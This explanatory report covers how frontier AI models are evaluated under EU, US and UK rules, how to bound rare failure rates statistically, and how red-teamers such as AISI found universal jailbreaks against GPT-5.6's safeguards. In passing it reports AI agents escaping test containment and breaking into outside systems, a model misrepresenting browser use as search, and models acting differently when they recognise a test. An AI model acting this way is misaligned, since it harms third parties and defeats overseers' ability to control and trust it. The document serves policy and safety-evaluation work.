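# Extended and repeated evaluation of AI systems beyond minimum compliance

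## What does the law require developers to test, and what goes beyond it?

Model evaluation is the planned testing of an artificial intelligence (AI) model to learn what it can do, what it tends to do and what people can make it do. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. Their developers have long run such tests to see whether a product works. Since August 2025, European Union law has also required some of these developers to test for severe harms, such as help with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack, and several US states have passed their own laws. Extended evaluation runs longer, searches more widely or allows more effort than the law requires. Repeated evaluation tests the same model, its updates or its successors again, on a schedule or after a change. Some developers, governments and independent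 groups do both, and how far they go beyond the legal minimum depends a good deal on where they are.

The simplest evaluation resembles a school exam, with a fixed set of questions or tasks and a score at the end. Red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make the system fail, is less orderly. Much of it targets safeguards, the measures meant to stop harmful use or behaviour, such as training a model to refuse or filtering its outputs. A model that refuses a plain request for a nerve agent recipe may give it to someone who claims to be writing a novel, and an exam that contains only the plain request will miss this. In tests of ability, a clumsy prompt or a missing tool can make a model look less able than it is, so testers work on elicitation, drawing out the model's full ability through better prompts, tools, extra training or more computing time. Elicitation has become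 harder now that many models work as agents, which take many steps by themselves with tools such as a browser or a command line. Testers have more to get wrong, and the agent can do real damage during the test.

A developer can test at several stages. During training, it can save intermediate copies of the model and run quick checks on them, though it can conclude little for certain about the finished product from the results. The next stage is internal use, when staff work with a model that customers cannot yet buy. This stage can last for months, and the model may have access to the company's own code and computers throughout. Before release, the developer tests the version it means to sell, including its safeguards, and usually describes the results in a system card, a report published with the model. After release, monitoring collects evidence of how the model handles tools, tasks and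 attacks from users that no tester thought of. The law covers these stages unevenly, and there is most disagreement about internal use.

### The European Union: a binding duty and a voluntary code

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires testing by providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", in practice the most advanced models on the European market. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. Under the text reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page, providers must evaluate their models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and must conduct and document adversarial testing (roughly, red-teaming). They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay" and keep the model and its hardware secure.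 Article 55 does not give a number of days, name outside testers or set a date for a second round of testing.

Under the same Article, a company may rely on a code of practice to show that it complies until the EU publishes a harmonised technical standard. That code is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but Article 55 binds companies whether or not they sign, and those that don't must show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance. Most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

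The Code's concrete terms are in its Safety and Security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces as *Safety & Security Chapter*. Signatories must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. They must also follow a structured process to look for other risks.

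Before a model goes on the market, the signatory carries out a full assessment of each risk. Its evaluations must be at least state of the art and must include open-ended testing, which has no fixed list of questions and looks for "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". Signatories are fairly free to choose their methods, but the chapter has stricter rules on elicitation. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people who might misuse it, and they must give the model the tools it is likely to have in real use. They must also test the safeguards under attack, for instance by trying to remove the model's refusals through further training.

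The chapter gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate testing period for most risks and methods, so a company could defend a shorter one. That period covers designing, debugging, running and analysing the tests. A team that spends two weeks building a test and one week reading the results has about a week left to run the model on it. The company must also give its testers enough computing power for long runs and re-runs, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

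Both the company's own team and independent external evaluators must test the model, with two exemptions. One covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have already been through the full process or have been on the market before the chapter came out. To use this exemption, the company must show that the new model scores at most slightly higher than the reference on light benchmarks, and that the company cannot reasonably foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question. A small, cheap variant of an existing model may well qualify, but a new flagship rarely will, since companies build flagships to score higher.

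The other exemption is for a company that looks for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. The company must start searching early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and must then treat the lack of external evaluation as an extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exemption depends heavily on who counts as qualified. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* explains that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, is developing a system for scoring evaluators on expertise and independence. That page also traces the role of external evaluators to Article 55(1)(b), the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, although that paragraph does not mention outsiders. If the AI Office holds to this reading, companies that have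 not signed the Code will also find it hard to do without external evaluators.

Under the Code, signatories also test their models before and after the full assessment. From training onwards, they run lighter evaluations at trigger points that they choose and justify themselves. A trigger might be a date, an amount of training computation, access for more users or a new tool. These evaluations can be automatic and need not meet the standards for the full assessment, but a worrying result should lead to further investigation.

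After release the company must update its report to the AI Office, and redo whatever part of the assessment no longer holds, when it has reason to think that its case for accepting the risks has been materially weakened. A serious incident could do that, or a new tool, or an advance in testing methods that exposes the old tests as too weak. For its most capable models it must also send an updated report at least every six months. This six-monthly duty falls away in any of three situations:

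- the model's abilities, tendencies and means of acting have not changed since the last report;
- the company will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month;
- the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every risk that the company has identified.

A developer with frequent releases could use the second exception often, though each successor needs its own assessment. The first exception depends only on the model. If the model stays the same while attackers develop new techniques, the regular schedule no longer requires a new report, and the developer has to notice the change and act on it under the more general duty.

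To support monitoring after release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies for the "similarly safe or safer" exemption. A company may delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days only in exceptional cases. Once a company learns that its model was involved in a serious incident, it has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

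The chapter does not require a company to get the AI Office's approval before release. The company decides whether the risks are acceptable and gives the AI Office its report by release day. It may send the full report up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company supplies an interim report without delay.

### How far the EU can enforce the duty

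Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, demand access to a model to evaluate it, require measures against a risk, and have a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Future of Life Institute, *Article 101*). Refusing to provide information or model access is itself grounds for a fine (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). The Commission nevertheless says it uses technical talks with companies first, and its formal powers only when talks are not enough.

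The AI Office quickly began using those powers, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Staffing may limit the Office more than its legal powers do. The chairs who led the chapter's drafting wanted 100 people in the Office's safety unit, but Agence Europe reported that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before the new powers took effect.

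The Act also has a gap around testing itself. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, notes that Article 2(8) also excludes these activities from the Act's scope. The exemption drew attention after two incidents in the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Constantin reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) that lawyers consider such testing exempt from the Act.

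The Commission can reply that Article 55 covers risks that may stem from the "development" of a model as well as from its sale. But this supports the Commission only if a model still in development already counts as a general-purpose model, and the definition seems to exclude it. Signatories to the Code have a weaker objection, because they have committed to assessing risks throughout a model's life, including development. Despite this legal uncertainty, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every instance in which a model breached containment and what they had changed since, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

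### The United States: publish a policy and follow it

In the United States, the binding rules come from the states, and they regulate disclosure more than testing. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that states which risks they test for, when they test, and what they do with the results.

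The framework must explain how the developer assesses whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, which SB 53 defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also explain how the developer uses third parties in those assessments. The statute does not prescribe specific tests or how long to spend on them. With each new or substantially modified model, the developer publishes a report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer may lawfully report that no outside evaluators took part, provided its framework did not promise that they would.

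SB 53 covers internal use more clearly than the EU's Act, whose reach at that stage is disputed. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, is similar to California's SB 53. Its duties begin in January 2027, and it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. Illinois's SB 315 adds a yearly independent audit starting in 2028. An auditor may confirm that a company ran every test it promised in its framework without finding out whether the tests were any good, so the value of the Illinois rule will depend on how closely auditors examine the tests themselves.

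Under this approach, the legal minimum varies from one company to the next. If one developer promises two months of red-teaming by outsiders in its framework and a rival promises none, only the first breaks the law by skipping it, so a cautious lawyer might well advise a company to promise less.

Federal policy lets developers decide whether to test their models. The tests for advanced models that the federal government finalised in August 2026 are voluntary. Other federal work on AI security uses the models but does not require anyone to test them. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a programme called Gold Eagle, in which government and industry use models such as Anthropic's Mythos to help find software vulnerabilities and fix them faster.

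### The United Kingdom: testing by consent

The United Kingdom has no law that requires a developer to test an advanced model for severe harms or to let the government test it. The AI Security Institute, a government body, evaluates models from the leading companies with their agreement. In their statement on the Future of Life Institute's page, the chairs of the EU drafting group cited the UK institute as a good example of how to recruit technical experts and remarked that it has no regulation to enforce.

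The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) lists what is missing, including statutory powers of access to models, independent verification of safety claims, controls on internal use, safety evidence before release, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop.

On 6 December 2026 the UK business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law that would require independent tests of advanced models. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he argued that a British law could achieve only so much because development is concentrated in the United States and China, and that acting alone could restrict access to technology from overseas. Judging by the headline of Constantin (2026), *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, he objects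 to any country legislating by itself. The EU's experience partly answers this objection, since most of the relevant developers signed its Code. But the EU is a much larger market, and a company that accepts outside testing to sell there might not do the same for Britain alone.

The government's position is less settled than the interview suggests. Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that in October the government tabled a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. A government can consistently want the power to test a model when it is worried and oppose a standing duty to have every advanced model tested. Such a power would not by itself give developers a minimum to meet.

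### One model in three places

Suppose a California developer with yearly revenue of $2 billion is using more than 10^26 operations to train a model more capable than any it has sold. It has signed the EU Code and plans to launch in Europe, California and the UK on the same day.

| | EU, as a signatory of the Code | California, under SB 53 | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it must test | The four named risks and any others it identifies; the safeguards, under attack; some open-ended testing | Whatever its own published framework commits it to test | Nothing |
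| Who tests | Its own team and independent external evaluators | Its own team; outsiders only if its framework promises them | The AI Security Institute, if the developer agrees |
| How often | Lighter tests at trigger points from training onwards; a full assessment before release and after material changes; an updated report at least every six months, with exceptions | As its framework provides; a public report with each new or substantially modified model; a summary of internal-use assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule | No set schedule |
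| Incident reports | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | No general duty for AI models |

In Europe, the work begins while the model is still training. The company must notify the Commission once it knows it is building one of the most advanced models. Under the Code, it must have its safety framework in place within four weeks of that notice and at least two weeks before launch. Because the new model outscores everything the company has sold, it doesn't qualify for the "similarly safe or safer" exemption, and the company has to appoint external evaluators. Both they and the in-house team are entitled to adequate time. If the external evaluators take the suggested 20 business days, the company has to give them a nearly finished model about a month before launch.

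California law requires little further testing. The company can use the European results in the report it publishes on launch day, as long as it has also met the commitments in its own framework. In Britain it could launch without telling the government anything, although a company of this size would probably have offered the AI Security Institute early access.

Suppose that ten weeks after launch the model, working as an agent, breaks into another firm's servers and copies some files, but nobody is hurt. If the intrusion amounts to a serious cybersecurity breach, the company has five days to report it to the AI Office. It may not have to report the intrusion in California, where the definition of a critical safety incident depends mostly on death, injury or catastrophic risk. Britain has no general duty to report AI incidents. The largest possible fine for this company would be about $60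 million in the EU and $1 million per violation in California.

A month later the company releases a smaller, cheaper version of the model. In Europe, it can skip the external evaluation if the new version scores no higher than the original and creates no new way of doing harm. In California, the company may have to publish a separate report for the new version, depending on whether it counts as a new or substantially modified model.

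### Longer, more often, more open to outsiders

A developer can go beyond the minimum by testing for longer. It might give red-teamers three months where the Code suggests 20 business days, or let an agent attempt each task hundreds of times instead of ten. When signatories plan how to protect a model from theft, the Code's security rules require them to consider groups of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on a single operation. Theft and misuse are different problems, but a group with those resources could also spend far longer than 20 business days attacking a model's safeguards, which is a reason to test for longer.

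It can also mean testing more often. A company might repeat its main tests every month instead of every six, or after each change to the model's tools, including changes it judges too small to trigger a new assessment under the Code.

A developer can also give outsiders more access and more freedom to publish. The most extensive form of this is the embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents over an extended period. No rule described above requires one, but the AI Office will hold a workshop on the practice in January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*. Article 55 ties evaluation to the state of the art, which the Code defines as the forefront of the field, beyond accepted best practice. A practice that a few companies adopt voluntarily can therefore in time become part of what the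 EU expects of every company the article covers.

A developer may do well in one of these respects and badly in another. For example, it could test a model in-house for six months without letting outsiders test it, or it could bring outsiders in for only a week.

Whether a test goes beyond the minimum also depends on the jurisdiction. Suppose independent biologists check, before release, whether a new flagship model could help someone make a pathogen. For a developer that has signed the EU Code, this kind of outside test is part of the minimum, unless the developer looks for qualified evaluators and finds none. California requires the test only of developers that have promised it in their own frameworks. In the United Kingdom, it is voluntary.

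## How much testing does it take to show that a failure is rare?

None of the rules above specifies how many trials a test must include. The number matters most when a developer reports that a model had no failures in a test. A failure too rare to appear in the test can still happen every day once millions of people use the model.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, and testers run n trials, each on a new random input from the same pool. Each trial has a chance of 1 − p of being clean, so the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, the testers rule out every value of p that would have given a clean run less than a 5% chance. The highest value they can't rule out solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

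p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With more than about 30 trials, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. The chance that this particular model fails less often than 3/n also depends on how likely a high failure rate was before the test, so it is not necessarily 95%.

After 10,000 clean trials, the true rate could still be as high as 0.03%. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 30,000 failures a day. To rule out more than one failure a day, a developer needs a bound of one in 100 million, which takes about 300 million clean trials. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n and the developer needs about 470 million trials.

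| Clean trials | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures a day at 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | 570,000 |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 140,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

The top two rows are the sizes of real tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined eight public evaluation suites, including the widely used AdvBench, which has 520 prompts. The largest had 2,100. A model that fails 1% of the time would have no failures on 520 prompts only 0.5% of the time, so seeing none is good evidence against a failure rate that high. But a model that fails 0.1% of the time would have no failures in 59% of such tests, and one that fails 0.01% of the time would have none in 95%. Kaur therefore wants developers to publish the upper bound on the failure rate for each type of harm,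 instead of reporting only that they saw no harmful outputs, as many do now.

### At least one failure, or success every time

People can ask a model the same thing more than once. If each attempt at getting a harmful answer works with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts works is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 0.1%, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts and a 99% chance in 4,600.

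A customer who relies on a model needs it to work every time. If p is now the chance of success on one run, the chance of succeeding on all k runs is p^k. An agent that completes a task 90% of the time has a 43% chance of completing it eight times in a row, but is almost certain to complete it at least once in eight runs. A developer who reports a result from repeated runs therefore has to say whether it measures success on every run or on at least one.

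In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of repetition by putting 313 plainly harmful requests to five small open models, without using tricks to get round their training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. The share rose from 1.6% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.3% to 18% for Olmo-3-7B.

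Another model judged the answers, and its mistakes accumulate too. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, then 63% of requests would appear to have produced a harmful answer even if the model never gave one. Olmo's 18% suggests that the judge makes this mistake less often, at least on Olmo's answers, so most of the rise for Llama and Qwen is probably real.

### Why a thousand repeats are not a thousand trials

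If a system fails 0.1% of the time on average, every prompt might fail about once in a thousand runs, or one prompt in a thousand might fail every time. A tester who runs a single randomly chosen prompt 1,000 times has a 63% chance of seeing a failure in the first case, but only a 0.1% chance in the second.

Real models are quite uneven in this way. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make harmful answers more likely. When asked how best to spread xenophobic attitudes, the model Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of giving a harmful answer. With the riskiest of the 25 rewordings, the chance was 19%. A million runs of the original wording without a harmful answer would not have revealed this risk.

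The same problem affects ordinary test scores. Testers usually report a score with a standard error, which estimates how much the score would vary if they drew a different set of questions. The usual formula treats every question as independent. In DROP, a reading test, 9,622 questions share 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage is likely to get several of its questions wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, a correction from the social sciences:

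SE²(clustered) = SE²(usual) + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different questions from the same cluster, such as one passage, s̄ is the average score over the whole test, and the sum runs over all such pairs, counting each in both orders. If a model tends to get questions on the same passage right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. If the questions are unrelated, the products roughly cancel. On DROP, Miller found a clustered error of 1.34 points where the usual formula gave 0.44. With an error three times as large, DROP's 9,622 questions provide about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the correction increased the error by only about 10%.

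Running each question several times averages out the luck in the model's answers, but not the luck in the choice of questions. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, asking each question twice instead of once cuts the variance of the score by a third, and asking it six times cuts the variance by five ninths. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, but adding new questions can keep reducing it.

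Clustered standard errors don't help safety testers when nothing fails, because every score then equals the average and the formula returns zero, as if there were no uncertainty. Testers have to assume a correlation instead. Kaur uses a standard approximation that divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a cluster and ρ is the correlation within it. Suppose a team writes 400 prompt templates and makes 25 variants of each, with a correlation of 0.1. Its 10,000 trials without a failure are then worth about 2,900 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 30,000 failures a day to about 100,000.

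Published results often omit the information a reader needs to make this correction. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model, in which four of 328 prompts led to a harmful response. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but did not say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so outsiders cannot work out how often a user would have received a harmful one.

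### Forecasting from the riskiest test queries

A test without failures still contains information about which queries came close to causing one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the closest queries to predict what will happen in a much larger deployment. The method has four steps.

1. For each test query, estimate the probability that the model produces the unwanted behaviour. A tester can sample many answers and count, or more cheaply read off the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful sentence.
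2. Turn each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Keep the ten highest scores. In a test of m queries, roughly a fraction i/(m + 1) of all queries would score above the i-th highest. Plot the logarithm of this fraction against the score and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to the fraction 1/n, where n is the number of queries in the deployment. Convert the score at that point back into a probability, which is the forecast for the riskiest of the n queries.

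The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the upper end of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. The method assumes the Gumbel shape, which is a straight line on this plot.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing the behaviour, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. On a straight line, every tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent of the riskiest query's probability by the same factor, here two thirds. The exponent goes from −4 at 1,000 queries to −2.7 at 10,000 and −1.8 at 100,000. The developer should therefore expect the riskiest of 100,000 queries to produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time, although no query in the test did so more than about once in 10,000 attempts.

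Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries per substance, made forecasts from a few of them and compared the forecasts with the rest. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their set-ups, some with only 100 test queries, the figure was 72%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The average error across set-ups was still a factor of 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some forecasts must have been wrong by much more than a factor of ten.

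Most of these experiments used the probability of one fixed sentence, but a model can give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller experiment, the team sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted when the riskiest query would have more than a 50% chance of producing useful instructions.

Later researchers have had mixed results with the method. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried it on real prompts that the public dataset WildChat marks as toxic, and measured the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the forecast for each of the eleven models was too low at some deployment sizes. At the worst size for each model, the true value was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. They explain that a small test can miss a rare, risky kind of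 prompt, so that the line describes only the ordinary prompts. The line can also be wrong because the tail curves.

Forty-four prompts is a harsh test, since Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000. In a separate analysis with 5,000 prompts, Schwarzer and Niekum found that forecasts for four of five scores were too high on average. They suggest training the model itself so that its worst failures fall on the line. This training cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings.

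Angell and colleagues estimated the chance of any harmful answer instead of the chance of the fixed sentence, and their forecasts for unseen queries were close. But this was a fairly easy test of the forecasts. The researchers randomly split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests into a test set and a "deployment" set, which was little more than twice as large and covered the same requests.

A developer can reasonably use these forecasts to decide where to test more. But they are best guesses and may be too low, so they can't replace an upper bound.

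### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers in older fields faced the same problem. Around 1990, some safety-critical systems had to fail less than once in a billion hours, as Littlewood and Strigini recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). By the rule of three, a tester would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini examined the other evidence an engineer might offer: the trend in failures as programmers fix faults, calculations from the reliability of the parts, and good engineering practice. They found that combining these lets an engineer demonstrate higher reliability, but not nearly enough, and concluded that nobody had a way to validate complex software to that standard.

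*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the calculation to self-driving cars. In the United States, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles of driving. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles (three divided by that rate) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years. Some other comparisons in the report would require hundreds of billions of miles.

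Testing is easier for AI developers in one way, because they can run thousands of conversations at once. If a short conversation costs one cent, 300 million of them cost $3 million, which a large developer could afford. Grading the conversations is harder. If an automatic grader notices only half of the real failures, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n. If it also flags one harmless conversation in 10,000, someone has to check 30,000 false alarms. For an agent whose tasks take hours, 300 million runs are infeasible.

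The RAND calculation also assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes, as Strigini pointed out in a mailing-list exchange that Derek Jones quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025). This assumption is hard to meet for a language model, because developers change its instructions, tools and safeguards while it is on sale, and then replace it. A clean record for the old version puts a bound on the new version's failure rate only if the developer has good reason to think that the change did not affect the failure in question.

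### When test inputs differ from real use

Every bound in this section assumes that the test inputs come from the same pool as the inputs the model will receive in use. Suppose a model handles 100 million conversations a day, 1% of them are in a language that the testers left out, and it fails in all of those. It could pass 300 million trials and then fail a million times a day. Agents add a further problem, because the steps of a long task depend on one another. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), which defines reliability over the mix of tasks that people bring to a model in practice, excludes agents for this reason. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

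Public test suites look little like everyday use. Kaur compared the wording of two of them, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found that prompts within the suites were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The suites were designed to test attacks, so this difference doesn't make them bad tests of attacks. But how well they represent attackers is unknown, because as far as Kaur knows there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

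OpenAI has tried to close the gap by testing on real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations that users had with an older model, removed the last reply and had the new model write one instead. They measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred and compared these rates with those after release. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, built from difficult prompts, cover only the categories of disallowed content. On those categories, the usual tests were right 54% of the time and the new method was right 92% of the time.

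Its estimates of the rates themselves were less consistent. The typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). But the team predicted that GPT-5.4 would use a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35 per 100,000. Most of that error seems to have come from differences between the simulation and the real product, which can be in the tools or in how the model is run. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same, largely because many of them barely changed.

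Tests with realistic inputs also need many messages to detect rare failures. OpenAI estimates that the method can detect failures as rare as about one in 200,000 messages. At 100 million messages a day, a misbehaviour slightly rarer than that would occur almost 500 times a day.

### Getting more from each trial

When testers can't run enough trials, they can use importance sampling, which means deliberately making failures more common and then correcting for the change. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to make it less safe, collect its answers and give each harmful answer a weight. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, and overall they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition.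 The method requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators often lack. It can also underestimate the failure rate if the altered model rarely fails in the ways the original does.

Testers can do the same with inputs, by learning which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong and sampling more of those. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses this approach to measure error rates between 0.1% and 0.01% to within about 1% of their value. Models that all scored above 99.9% had failure rates that differed by a factor of up to 2.4, a difference that a normal test of a few thousand questions would miss.

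In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare failure in stages, using only the model's replies. They run a batch of prompts, keep those whose replies come closest to the failure, generate similar prompts that do at least as badly, and repeat. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, and a fifth of the prompts after three stages produce the failure, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or one in 5,000. They estimated how often models produce extremely long answers with as few as 200 runs. However, their prompts are strings of word fragments chosen by a mathematical rule, so the results can help compare models under the same conditions but don't show how often real users would see the failure.

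Testers can also choose trials that an unsafe model is unlikely to pass. Kaur gives the example of a campaign by skilled attackers that would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If a model withstands one such campaign, the odds that it is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Testers would need about 4,400 trials without a failure to get the same evidence from a fixed list of prompts on which an unsafe model fails 0.1% of the time and an acceptable one half as often. A campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the attackers send, because each prompt builds on the last.

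The natural way to get the 90% figure is to run the tests on a model that the testers know to be unsafe. Developers routinely build such models, according to Kaur, but almost none publish how often their tests catch them. Without that number, an outsider can't tell whether a failed attack is evidence of a safe model or of a weak attack.

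## How does red-teaming work, and what does more of it find?

Red-teamers build each attack on the last, so a few hours of their work can expose a flaw that thousands of fixed prompts miss. Armies and computer security teams used the method first. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes how a red team attacks its own organisation's systems, within limits that prevent lasting damage, and suggests extending the practice to AI.

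### One exercise from start to finish

OpenAI released GPT-5.6, a family of three models, in July 2026. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI tested the models' safeguards against people seeking help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. The testers looked mainly for universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak gets a model to give an answer that its safeguards should block, and a universal one works on many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each. A serious attack takes many steps, so a jailbreak that unlocks only one answer is much less useful to an attacker.

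Four private red-teaming organisations got access on 3 June, five weeks before the release. They attacked a copy of the product and, unlike real attackers, could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations and immediately see how the filters labelled each attempt. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had similar access and also knew the exact wording of OpenAI's policy.

Both people and programs made the attempts. OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single A100, a common AI chip.

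To grade an attack, the testers first checked whether it produced prohibited answers to several requests. They then tried promising attacks on longer tests such as CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, because a jailbreak can make a model less capable. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that one jailbreak lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science exam from 74% to 49%, and another lowered it to 32%. The best jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search barely reduced the model's capability. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models, solved 83.0% of the CyberGym tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With blocking on, the jailbreak still succeeded on 10% of the tasks.

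OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards and reran the attack, and its success rate fell to zero. But the retest covered only that attack. In its own testing, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, often within hours, even though OpenAI improved the system in response to AISI's findings. Before launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

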